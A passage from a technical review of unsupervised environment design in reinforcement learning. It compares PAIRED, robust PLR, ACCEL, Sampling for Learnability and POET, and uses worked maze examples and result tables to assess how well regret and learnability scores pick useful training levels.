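| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
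| Slipping | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.7 |

Of the signals so far, only true regret separates the unsolved maze from the impossible one, and it also correctly gives the coin-flip maze 0. PAIRED's estimate separates the unsolved maze from the impossible one only if the antagonist can solve the former, and it is always too high on average for the coin-flip maze. In that maze, the antagonist finds the exit at least once in four attempts with probability 15/16, while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimate averages about 0.44. More attempts increase the error, since the antagonist's best return approaches 1. Subtracting the protagonist's mean return from the antagonist's would give 0 on average, but Dennis and colleagues' best versions also replaced negative estimates with 0, which would stop chance differences from cancelling out.

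At first the two agents are about equally skilled, and the estimate favours intermediate difficulty even without a speed bonus. With q = p and four attempts, it is 0 for mazes that the agents always or never solve and highest for those they solve 37 per cent of the time. It ranks levels much as p(1−p) does, and it too gives high scores to levels whose outcome depends only on chance. Real regret starts to matter once the antagonist can do something that the protagonist cannot.

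### The results of 2020

Dennis and colleagues trained all agents to find the exit of a maze while seeing only a 5 by 5 patch of tiles. With domain randomisation and worst-case training, the mazes that the agents could solve did not get longer over time. The researchers also tested a worst-case version with several adversaries and agents, their nearest equivalent to the evolutionary method POET, and it did no better. Under PAIRED, the mazes began with few walls and short routes and became more complex. The protagonist learned to solve mazes whose shortest path averaged about 15 steps.

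They then tested the agents on mazes designed by people. The percentages below come from five training runs per method and ten attempts per run.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All methods did well on the two easiest tests, which only changed the number of walls. PAIRED led in the mazes with long routes. Its results show that a learned adversary could produce useful mazes where the older methods mostly failed. They give only a rough idea of the success rate to expect, because they amount to 20 and 9 successes in 50 attempts, and attempts by the same trained agent are not independent evidence about a method. Later methods that replay random levels have beaten these results with much less training.

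The other main experiment used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The adversary could apply extra torque to the joints, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over the first 300 iterations. At full strength, the worst-case adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. Under PAIRED, the antagonist received the same torques as the protagonist, so the adversary could earn a reward only if hopping remained possible. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction, the protagonist trained with PAIRED collected more reward than the robot trained against the worst-case adversary. The comparison shows that PAIRED can do without a hand-set limit on the adversary's strength, but not that it beats a worst-case adversary with a well-tuned limit.

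### How training collapses

The adversary has a harder learning problem than either agent. It makes 52 decisions to build a maze, each with 169 possible positions, and receives a single reward, the regret, at the end. If the fortieth wall cuts off the exit, the adversary gets a regret of 0 but can't tell which wall caused it. The same maze may also give a different reward later in training, because the agents keep changing. When both agents fail every maze, the adversary learns nothing because all mazes give the same reward.

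The way the adversary places objects also affects how much the protagonist learns. Dennis and colleagues tried an adversary that moved through the grid tile by tile and chose whether to put a wall, the exit, the agent or nothing on each one. The protagonist then solved paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 with the usual adversary. The researchers suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, on which neither agent can start to learn.

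Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, identify two ways training then goes wrong. One is a collapse in entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The adversary stops exploring early in training and keeps producing a narrow set of designs. In their maze experiments, it used fewer and fewer walls, and the protagonist ended up practising in nearly empty grids.

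The other problem is that the protagonist falls behind the antagonist. This happened in a racing game in which the adversary draws a track by choosing 12 control points and the agents earn a reward for each stretch they cover. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. After 5 million, the protagonist still could not drive round tracks that the antagonist found easy, although both had trained with the same algorithm on the same tracks. Jiang and colleagues saw the same decline.

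This outcome is consistent with the argument about the easiest failed level. A simple round track that the antagonist drives quickly and the protagonist cannot drive at all has very high regret, so the adversary keeps producing it. The argument assumes that the protagonist will then learn the track and force the adversary to move on. When the protagonist is stuck in a bad policy, nothing ends the repetition.

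Agents that are too similar cause the opposite problem. If the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist can bring the estimated regret close to 0 just by matching it, even on levels where both perform badly. The curriculum then stalls, as Gur and colleagues point out, although the true regret may still be large.

### Entropy, imitation and random edits

Mediratta and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest is a bonus for entropy, which rewards the adversary and both agents for keeping their choices varied. Another is behavioural cloning: at regular intervals, the protagonist's update includes a penalty for differing from the antagonist's action probabilities,

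L = L_PPO + D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P)

where L_PPO is the usual training loss and the second term measures how far the protagonist's policy π_P is from the antagonist's policy π_A. A weighting coefficient, omitted here, sets the strength of the imitation. It gives a protagonist that has fallen behind something to learn from on levels it never solves, much as Bob learned from Alice's trajectories in OpenAI's version of asymmetric self-play. In a two-way version, the antagonist also copies the protagonist.

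The table gives the average return on 20 unseen tracks modelled on Formula One circuits, and the average success rate on 12 unseen mazes after training with two limits on the number of walls. The researchers ran each method ten times on the tracks and five times on the mazes. The last row shows methods that replay levels without a learned adversary. The first two columns use robust PLR, and the third uses ACCEL, which also edits the levels it replays.

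| Method | Racing return | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0 to 60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| With entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| With one-way copying | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| With two-way copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| With bonus and one-way copying | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| With bonus and two-way copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Replay without an adversary | 531 | 64% | 61% |

Only the entropy bonus helped by itself in all three tests. Copying helped greatly in the racing game, where the protagonist had fallen behind. In the mazes with 25 walls, copying without the bonus was slightly worse than plain PAIRED. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents were already doing about equally well there, so the antagonist had little to gain from copying. Copying also has an inherent drawback, because the adversary's reward depends on a difference between the agents, which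 copying shrinks.

Part of the improvement may come from a weak baseline. Plain PAIRED had no entropy bonus in these experiments, although Dennis and colleagues had used one for the adversary in their own tests on unfamiliar mazes. The researchers also chose settings by performance on three of the 20 tracks and three of the 12 mazes included in the final averages. This selection does little to explain a rise from 26 to 641, but it makes smaller differences less certain, such as the one between PAIRED with a bonus and ACCEL in the last column, where the standard errors are 13 and 3 percentage points.

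The third remedy replaces the trained adversary network with a program that keeps high-regret levels and edits them at random, still using the gap between protagonist and antagonist as the score. On the mazes with 0 to 60 walls, this raised PAIRED's success rate from 21 to 50 per cent, about as much as the entropy bonus did. In another experiment with ten runs, random edits combined with one-way copying reached 79 per cent, compared with 75 for ACCEL. ACCEL had scored 61 per cent in the earlier five runs, so the 4-point lead is weak evidence that the combination is better. Adding the entropy bonus to the combination lowered its result to 61 per cent.

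This comparison shows that two agents can supply a usable estimate of regret even when no network learns to build levels. Much of PAIRED's trouble in the mazes seems to come from training that network. But the entropy bonus recovered about as much while keeping the learned adversary, so the results do not show that learned adversaries cannot work.

### Building websites instead of mazes

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) applied PAIRED to agents that fill in web forms, for example to book a flight. The adversary chooses how many pages a simulated website has, then adds elements one at a time from a set of 40. Twenty-six of these are active, such as a field for a surname, and each adds an instruction that the agent must follow. The rest, such as banners and menus, are mostly distractions. The adversary can also add nothing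 at a given step.

The original PAIRED failed to learn in this setting. One reason the researchers give is that both agents did about equally badly at first, which made the estimated regret tiny. Their replacement, Flexible PAIRED, has no fixed antagonist. Whichever agent does better on a website plays that part:

Regret = max(R_A, R_P) − ½(R_A + R_P)

R_A and R_P are the two agents' returns, and the formula equals half the absolute difference between them, so it is never negative. The weaker agent always has a stronger one to catch up with. Suppose two equally skilled agents each attempt a task once, independently, and receive a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Their results differ with probability 2p(1−p), so the expected value of the formula is p(1−p). Under these assumptions, Flexible PAIRED rewards the adversary for learnability, and the coin-flip maze would receive the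 highest possible expected score.

The researchers also tied the size of the website to the agents' performance. They added a term to the adversary's loss that pushes it to skip more steps when the better agent's reward is low or negative, and to add more elements when that reward is positive. This gives the adversary a training signal even when the agents' scores are nearly equal. The term improved both the original and the flexible version. Agents trained with the flexible version and this term completed over 80 per cent of tasks at the easiest of four difficulty levels, on test sites they had not seen in training. A fixed schedule that made elements steadily more likely did better early in training than the flexible version without the term, but then got worse because the sites became too hard for the agents.

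Flexible PAIRED did less well in mazes. Dennis and colleagues had tried the same idea and found that it beat domain randomisation and worst-case training but not the version with a fixed antagonist. They attribute this to the adversary and antagonist no longer cooperating, since their theorem on worst-case regret requires cooperation. Mediratta and colleagues found a similar order when they combined each version with random edits. The flexible version scored 36 per cent and the fixed one 50 per cent. A flexible antagonist may therefore help mainly where the original signal is too weak for learning to start.

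In 2022, Gur and colleagues extended the method to a population of agents and controlled difficulty more explicitly. In addition to regret, the adversary receives N/N_max if the best agent's return is above an upper threshold and −N/N_max if it is below a lower one, where N is the number of elements the adversary has placed and N_max is the maximum allowed. Adding elements therefore increases this reward only when at least one agent can cope with them. The researchers report success rates of about 90 per cent on the hardest tasks, four times those of the strongest baseline. The new term works even when all the agents perform equally well, and it is more similar to Goal GAN's bounds on the success rate than to regret.

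Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, describe a method inspired by PAIRED that replaces regret with a different reward. The teacher observes the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels, and its reward is the total improvement in those scores after a period of training, minus a penalty for uneven improvement. Each of the teacher's decisions takes a whole period of student training to evaluate, so the researchers also train a second model to imitate how a student's scores change and use its output as additional practice for the teacher. They report better results than PAIRED and ACCEL when only a limited number of training environments is available.

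## Replaying and editing levels by estimated regret, and what the estimates measure

The level-building network is the hardest part of PAIRED to train, but a teacher can seek high-regret levels without one. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang and colleagues combined the regret objective with prioritized level replay (PLR). A generator draws random levels, and the teacher stores and replays those with the highest estimated student regret.

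### Why training on less data can help

In the resulting method, robust PLR, the student still plays each new level so that the teacher can score it, but only the replays update the student's policy. If half of all episodes are on new levels, the student learns from only the other half.

The reason for discarding the rest comes from game theory. Suppose a share r of the training episodes is on levels chosen for maximum regret and the others are on random levels. Jiang and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

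2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − r)

where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and half of the training on random levels, this bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1 anyway. At r = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and it reaches 0 only when the student trains on nothing but replays. Random levels weaken the guarantee because they reward a policy that does well on typical levels, even if it fails on rare ones with more structure. The proof assumes that the teacher knows the true regret.

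Students trained with robust PLR solved more unseen mazes than those trained with PLR or domain randomisation, after the same number of policy updates. Both forms of PLR took fewer than 250 million steps to beat the result PAIRED reached after 3 billion. In the racing game, robust PLR beat PLR on the 20 Formula One tracks with half as many updates. The two versions of PLR also differ in how they score levels, so robust PLR's gain may not come entirely from discarding data.

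The same paper introduces REPAIRED, which replaces the random generator with PAIRED's adversary. The protagonist and the antagonist each have a buffer of high-regret levels. They train on replayed levels and play the adversary's new levels only to score them. New and replayed levels are now both chosen for high regret, so in theory the guarantee holds without the loss caused by random levels. REPAIRED clearly improved on PAIRED in both environments, but it did worse than domain randomisation in the racing game. The adversary's mazes eventually became as complex as those PLR had selected, but PLR reached that complexity in a fraction of the updates. Random search with a good filter was therefore more effective than a trained generator in these fairly small design spaces.

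### Two estimates of regret

Robust PLR has no antagonist, so the teacher estimates regret from the student's own results and its critic. Jiang and colleagues propose two scores. Positive value loss keeps only the positive part of the advantage estimate A_t that PLR already uses:

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

Maximum Monte Carlo compares the critic's predictions with R_max, the highest return that the student has ever obtained on the level:

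MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

Here T is the length of the episode. With positive value loss, a better result than predicted counts as evidence that the student could do better in general. Jiang and colleagues warn that this estimate is highly biased, because A_t depends on the student's current policy, which may be poor. R_max does not have this problem, since it stays the same if the policy gets worse.

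The table gives both scores for the six test mazes, with the same simplifications as in the PLR calculation: no discounting, λ = 1, and a critic that makes the same prediction throughout an episode. R_max is 1 for every maze the student has solved at least once. The last two columns again use a critic that predicts 0.2 for every maze.

| Maze | True regret | PVL, accurate critic | MaxMC, accurate critic | PVL, critic predicts 0.2 | MaxMC, critic predicts 0.2 |
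|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Half-learned | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Solvable but not yet solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Slipping | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.8 |

With an accurate critic, positive value loss equals p(1−p). Maximum Monte Carlo equals the true regret in four of the six mazes. It is 0 instead of 1 in the unsolved maze, because the student has never succeeded there, and 0.5 instead of 0 in the coin-flip maze, because it uses the return from a lucky success as the best attainable return. A single success in the unsolved maze would raise its maximum Monte Carlo score to about 1, the highest of the six, while its positive value loss would stay close to 0.

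With the poor critic, positive value loss is 0.8p, so it ranks the mazes by success rate and puts the mastered one first. Maximum Monte Carlo gives the same score to every maze the student has ever solved. Both scores therefore depend on a critic that can predict how well the student will do on each level.

### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

Robust PLR can only wait for the random generator to produce a suitable maze. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, propose making new levels out of old ones that scored well. Their method is called ACCEL, short for Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels. In the maze experiments, it works as follows:

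1. The teacher fills part of the buffer with very simple levels, such as rooms without any inner walls.
2. It draws a level from the buffer, favouring high scores, and the student trains on it.
3. The teacher makes a few random edits to that level, for example by adding or removing walls or moving the exit.
4. The student plays the edited level without updating its policy, and the teacher computes its positive value loss.
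5. The edited level enters the buffer if its score is high enough. The cycle then returns to step 2, and from time to time the teacher also tests a fresh level from the generator.

The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so the neighbours of a high-regret level are good candidates. An edit can make a maze slightly harder when the student has almost mastered it, or slightly easier when the student rarely solves it. Over many rounds of editing, empty rooms turn into mazes with more walls and longer routes than the mazes PLR finds.

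Parker-Holder and colleagues trained students on small mazes for 20,000 updates and tested them on unseen ones. Averaged over the middle half of the results, the success rate was close to 100 per cent with ACCEL and below 80 per cent with robust PLR. On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, ACCEL's students succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts and PLR's in 25 per cent, averaged over five training runs each, while the other methods failed. The successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

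Both methods used the same score, so this gain comes from the levels available to the teacher. Edits are only part of the difference, since ACCEL also starts with simpler levels. Adding edits to PLR without the simple start improved performance in both the mazes and a walking task, but the simple start mattered more for walking.

### BipedalWalker and the comparison with POET

In BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot crosses stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. When eight terrain settings could vary, ACCEL reached about 75 per cent of the maximum score on the tests, almost three times the result of robust PLR. For a later version with five settings, the table gives the percentage of test episodes that the walker completed, averaged over ten training runs.

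| Test terrain | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4 | 7 | 44 |
| Pits | 20 | 58 | 61 |
| Rough ground | 23 | 13 | 73 |
| Stairs (absent from training) | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Mixed obstacles | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Extremely challenging | 1 | 2 | 12 |

ALP-GMM, the learning-progress teacher, did about as well as ACCEL on pits but much worse elsewhere. Most of its original walking experiments had varied only two settings.

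The category "extremely challenging" comes from POET, an evolutionary method that develops populations of terrains and walkers together. A terrain qualifies if its stumps, pits and roughness all exceed set thresholds. The share of such terrains in ACCEL's buffer grew during training, although the teacher had no reward for extreme settings. ACCEL also used far less experience than POET, about 2 billion steps. The paper is inconsistent about the ratio, giving it as less than 0.05 per cent of POET's total in one place and less than 0.5 per cent in another.

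Parker-Holder and colleagues rebuilt six extremely challenging terrains from the settings in POET's published results, without running POET themselves, and gave each of ACCEL's ten walkers 100 attempts at each terrain. Success rates were low, although nine of the walkers completed at least one terrain at least once. The test was harder for ACCEL in one respect, because its walkers faced a new random version of the terrain at every attempt, while POET's had practised on a single fixed version. POET also trains a specialist for each terrain, whereas ACCEL trains one walker for all of them. The comparison shows that ACCEL can find terrains with comparable settings with much less computation, but not that its walker can match POET's specialists on them.

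### What the scores measured on 2,500 levels

ACCEL's results suggested that estimated regret was a good guide to useful levels. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested this directly in JaxNav, a simulation in which a wheeled robot uses range sensors to drive round obstacles to a goal. The researchers wanted to know why PLR and ACCEL had failed to beat domain randomisation in a version with several robots.

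The researchers took the best single robot trained by PLR with maximum Monte Carlo, ran it on random levels, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bins of success rate, from never solved to always solved. They then ran the robot on these levels again and compared the average regret scores with the success rate p and with learnability, p(1−p). Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones.

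In the maze calculation, if the critic were accurate, positive value loss would equal learnability, and maximum Monte Carlo would fall steadily as the success rate rose. The calculation fits JaxNav only approximately, because the robot also receives penalties for collisions and small rewards for getting closer to the goal. Even so, a good critic should have produced a clearer pattern than the one Rutherford and colleagues found.

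Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic's predictions were poor because the robot sees so little. Its sensors reach 6 metres and cannot detect anything through walls. Two levels can therefore look the same from the start even if the robot always solves one and always gets stuck in the other, so the critic has to predict something in between for both. The last columns of the maze table show an extreme case of this, in which positive value loss follows the success rate. The explanation is a hypothesis, and the test covers only one trained robot in one environment.

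Measured by learnability, the levels that PLR and ACCEL stored in their buffers were hardly better than randomly drawn ones. Averaged over training, the stored levels had a mean learnability of 0.01 to 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25, and the student already solved them 84 to 97 per cent of the time. Randomly drawn levels also had a mean learnability of 0.01, although a different student played them.

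### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not use the critic to choose levels. The default settings are in brackets:

1. The teacher draws N random levels (5,000), and the student plays on each for L steps (2,000) without updating its policy.
2. The teacher computes the success rate p for each level and keeps the K levels with the highest p(1−p) (1,000).
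3. The student trains for T updates (50). In each update, a share ρ of the levels (0.5) comes from this buffer, each stored level being equally likely, and the rest are random.
4. The teacher replaces the whole buffer by returning to step 1.

The researchers adjusted these settings for each environment. In JaxNav, the buffer held only 100 levels and the student trained on no others. A small buffer makes sense when useful levels are rare. If levels of intermediate difficulty have an average learnability of 0.2 and all others have 0, a mean of 0.01 across random levels implies that one in 20 is of intermediate difficulty, or about 250 in a batch of 5,000. The levels that SFL selected had a mean learnability of 0.22 and a mean success rate of 59 per cent.

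SFL's main drawback is the extra play it requires. In JaxNav, each search takes 10 million steps, while the 50 updates between searches use about 6.6 million. In Minigrid, where the teacher draws 25,000 levels at a time, the search takes 50 million steps for every 6.6 million of training. These steps run quickly on a graphics processor, because thousands of levels run in parallel and the student computes no gradients. One search in Minigrid took 2.2 seconds, and the training that followed took 35 seconds. The method would be much less attractive with a slow simulator.

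### Success on the worst levels

Researchers usually test students on a few levels designed by hand, which may not reveal rare failures. Rutherford and colleagues instead measure conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst cases. They draw 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and let the student attempt each one ten times. They then select the α per cent of levels with the lowest success rates, run the student on those again, and report the average success rate from the second run only.

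The second run corrects for bad luck. Suppose a student solves every level 90 per cent of the time. In ten attempts at each level, it will succeed seven times or fewer on about 7 per cent of the levels. These levels would look difficult after the first run, but the student would solve them about 90 per cent of the time on the second. At α = 100, the measure is the average success rate over all the levels.

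Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with the older methods in four environments, with five or ten runs per method:

- In JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α.
- In JaxNav with four robots, SFL outperformed all the other methods, both on random levels and on levels designed by hand.
- In Minigrid, most methods were about equal on the usual hand-designed mazes, and SFL was ahead on the worst random ones.
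- In XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals of the game also vary, SFL beat PLR and domain randomisation. ACCEL does not apply there, because the levels come from a fixed database.

The extra play does not explain most of these results, because the researchers roughly matched computing time in the single-robot and XLand tests, and SFL was no slower in Minigrid. With four robots, they matched the number of updates instead, and a run took about 25 hours on one machine for SFL and 18 for ACCEL. Most of SFL's advantage with one robot and in Minigrid concerns rare failures. On Minigrid levels with at most 30 walls instead of 60, the methods performed very similarly even by the new measure.

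### What happened with exact regret

Regret can still be a good signal, even though these estimates of it failed. In JaxNav with one robot, Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL's procedure with the score 1−p and let the teacher draw only solvable levels. JaxNav's physics has no randomness, so the best attainable success rate on a solvable level is 1, and 1−p is close to the true regret. This version was the only method to match SFL on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. So the older methods fell short in that environment mainly because they estimated regret badly.

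The teacher in this test had information it would normally lack. When it used 1−p on unfiltered levels, it did poorly because impossible levels also received the maximum score. The researchers also tested a more practical score, which is 0 for levels the student has never solved and otherwise higher for levels with lower success rates. This worked about as well as p(1−p) in JaxNav but poorly in XLand-Minigrid. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) also object, in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, that regret measures how much the student could improve on a level, not whether it can currently learn from it. The oracle result is therefore good evidence against the two estimates, but weaker evidence that exact regret would work as well as learnability elsewhere.

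Sampling uniformly from all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than SFL but still beat the older methods in both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid. Much of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out levels that the student always or never solves, as Goal GAN's window does. Moving the score's peak away from p = 0.5 in JaxNav worked best at 0.6 and badly at 0.99. PLR and ACCEL did better with learnability as the score than with maximum Monte Carlo, but neither matched SFL, so SFL's search procedure seems to help as well.

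### New estimates and better critics

Some researchers have since replaced estimated regret with learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1−p) to choose levels and cites the weak correlations as the reason. The older scores are still in use, and *TABX* (2026), a multi-agent battle simulator, provides both for PLR and ACCEL.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, try to repair the estimate instead. They point out that positive value loss rewards levels on which the student does better than expected, whereas on a challenging level it is more likely to do worse. Their score, maximised negative advantage, looks for occasions when the student was in a promising position and then failed to make use of it. Without discounting and with λ = 1, the score at step t is

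G_t = max_k [r_t + … + r_{k−1} + V(s_k)] − R

where k runs over the steps from t to the end of the episode and R is the return that the student actually obtained from step t on. The teacher averages G_t over the episode and sets the score to 0 if the student has never solved the level. Otherwise an overconfident critic could give impossible levels high scores.

In the simplified mazes, where the critic predicts a constant v, G_t is 0 after a success and v after a failure. The expected score is v(1−p), which again equals p(1−p) if the critic is accurate. The two scores differ when the critic cannot distinguish between levels. Positive value loss is then highest for the levels that the student solves most often, while the new score is highest for those it solves least often, excluding those it has never solved. The coin-flip maze still gets a positive score, and the unsolved maze still gets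 0.

Mead and colleagues found that the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL in Minigrid, over eight runs. The improvement was larger in mazes with a key and a locked door, where few random levels require the student to use the key. In these mazes, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older scores but was the best of the replay methods with the new one. SFL also did poorly. The researchers suggest that an episode's final outcome contains too little information in such mazes. This result limits the case for learnability, which had looked strong in Rutherford and colleagues' four environments.

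The same paper returns to learned generators with DEGen, which builds each part of a maze only when the student is about to see it. The generator can therefore receive a reward at every step. PAIRED's adversary received one only at the end, which was a major difficulty for it. With the new score and training mazes of 17 by 17 or 21 by 21 tiles, DEGen did substantially better than PLR and ACCEL, but it took about four times as long to train.

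*TRACED* (2025) adds information about the environment's transitions to the estimate of regret. *PACE* (2026) argues against scores that inherit the critic's errors and instead ranks levels by how much the policy's parameters change. This score doesn't use the critic's predictions directly, but a large change is not always an improvement, since luck alone changes the parameters in the coin-flip maze.

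The critic may also get worse during training. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) studied PLR in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, over 2 billion steps. In the most complex setting, positive value loss stayed high although the student rarely solved the replayed levels and their learnability was low, and the critic became worse at predicting which situations would lead to higher returns. The error in JaxNav was different, because the scores there favoured mastered levels, but in both cases a high score did not identify levels that the student could sometimes solve.

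The researchers then left PLR's rule unchanged and stabilised the student's network by limiting the size of its parameters and training the critic to predict a distribution over ranges of values instead of a single number. The critic ranked outcomes more accurately, positive value loss fell and the student solved more levels. The learnability of the replayed levels rose in the medium setting but fell late in training in the most complex one, so more learnable levels cannot fully explain the gain. SFL and domain randomisation, which do not use the critic to choose levels, also improved. At least part of the benefit must therefore come from the student learning more from whatever levels it receives.

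## POET: evolving environments and agents together

The replay methods rank levels by a score, whereas a minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail test, and a level gains nothing by passing it by a wide margin. Goal GAN's bounds on the success rate are a similar test. In an evolutionary algorithm, the criterion determines which candidates may join the population or have offspring, and random mutation produces new candidates.

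In 2017, Brant and Stanley used minimal criteria to evolve mazes together with the neural networks that solve them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) identifies two limits of this method. Nothing pushes a network to get better at a maze it already solves, and the algorithm discards a slightly harder maze that no current network solves, even if a network could learn to solve it with a little training. POET therefore trains its agents and accepts environments on which they make some progress. It has no final task and is meant to keep producing new problems along with their solutions.

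### One round of POET

The environments are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, the same kind that ACCEL's authors later used. Each course has its own agent, a neural network that controls the walker. The agent earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or using its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with at least 230 points. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained agent, then repeats three operations:

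1. At regular intervals, it mutates courses whose agents score at least 200, and admits some of the resulting courses to the population.
2. In every iteration, each agent trains on its own course.
3. At regular intervals, it tries every agent on every other course. If a visiting agent does better than the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

The training algorithm is an evolution strategy. It makes n = 512 copies of the agent's parameters θ, adds different random noise to each copy and lets each one walk the course. The parameters then move in the directions that brought high scores:

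θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) Σ_i E(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Here ε_i is the random direction for copy i, σ is the size of the noise, E is the score on the course and α is the learning rate. The method does not use a critic, and POET could use any other reinforcement learning algorithm instead.

Suppose an agent scores 240 on a course with stumps up to 0.4 high, which makes the course eligible to reproduce. Mutation raises the maximum stump height to 0.6 and adds gaps up to 0.8 wide, and a new random seed fixes the layout. A copy of the parent's agent scores 120 on this new course. The minimal criterion for admission requires a score between 50 and 300, so the new course passes.

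POET then measures novelty as the average distance between the course's parameters and those of its five nearest neighbours among all present and past courses. The distance to the parent, for example, is √(0.2² + 0.8²), or about 0.82. If the course ranks high enough in novelty, POET tests all the other agents on it, both as they are and after one training step. Suppose an agent from a course with wide gaps scores 190. It becomes the new course's agent, and the pair joins the population. If it had scored 310, POET would have rejected the course as too easy in a second check. When the population exceeds 20 courses, POET removes the oldest one and its agent.

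The paper describes the ranking in two ways. In the supplement, POET admits the most novel courses first, as it does in the researchers' later account of the method. In the main text, it admits the lowest-scoring courses first, which would partly turn the criterion back into a score by favouring the hardest courses that pass.

The bounds are also looser than "neither too easy nor too hard" suggests. The upper limit of 300 is above the 230 points that count as success, so POET can admit a course that the agent already completes. To reach the lower limit of 50, an agent that falls must first earn at least 150 points, because a fall deducts 100, whereas an agent that stops safely needs only 50.

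The six test mazes give rewards of only 0 or 1, so the bounds have to be success rates. Suppose a similar teacher admits mazes with rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and lets a maze reproduce once its agent reaches 0.8. With accurate measurements, it admits the half-learned, slipping and coin-flip mazes, as Goal GAN's window does. But the coin-flip maze can't take over the curriculum, because its agent never gets above 0.5 and so the maze never reproduces. It takes up one of 20 places until newer mazes replace it. The teacher rejects both the unsolved maze and the impossible one. POET's published algorithm does this before agents from other courses try the maze, so the teacher would lose the unsolved maze even if one of those agents could solve it.

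### Courses that other training methods failed to solve

Wang and colleagues first let POET vary a single type of obstacle at a time. They then trained new agents directly on three of the courses POET had solved, using the same evolution strategy. The best of five runs scored 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below 230. These agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, which avoids the 100-point penalty for falling. The evolution strategy was a reasonable choice for the comparison because it had previously handled the standard hard version of the environment.

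A curriculum might avoid this trap, so the researchers also built one for each target. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacle settings towards the target in small random increments. The agent moved to the next course when it scored 200, the threshold POET uses for reproduction. Each run received as many training steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to the target. This budget excludes the steps POET used on other branches, although no one could have known in advance which branch would lead to a solution.

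The targets came from three POET runs with stumps, gaps and roughness enabled. Each run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. A course counts as "challenging" if it meets one of three conditions, "very challenging" if it meets two and "extremely challenging" if it meets all three. The conditions are stumps of at least 2.4 (1.2 times the value in the standard hard version), gaps of at least 6.0 (2 times) and roughness of at least 4.5 (4.5 times). The single-path curriculum often solved the challenging targets but failed on the harder ones.

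Both comparisons favour POET because every target was a course that POET had already solved. POET's success rate was therefore 100 per cent by construction, and the test could not include a course that the simple curriculum could solve and POET could not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target set in advance. Each course also has only one POET score, which the significance tests treat as POET's average. The tests show that the control runs fell well short of that score, but not how often a new POET run would find and solve a similar course. The results are still good evidence that direct training gets stuck on courses that the walker is physically able to complete.

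### How transfer helped a walker stand up

In one run, the first agent learned to cross flat ground on its knees. This worked well enough that further training brought little change. At iteration 400, POET created a child course with small stumps and gave it a copy of the kneeling agent, which often stumbled. Over several hundred iterations, this copy learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tried it on the original flat course, where it did better than the kneeling agent and replaced it. After more training there, the standing agent scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent when the researchers trained it for 3,000 iterations without transfer.

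A curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would not have sent the agent from the course with stumps back to flat ground, which is easier. The kneeling agent had also long passed the 230-point threshold, so a teacher that stops practice on solved tasks would not have searched for a better gait.

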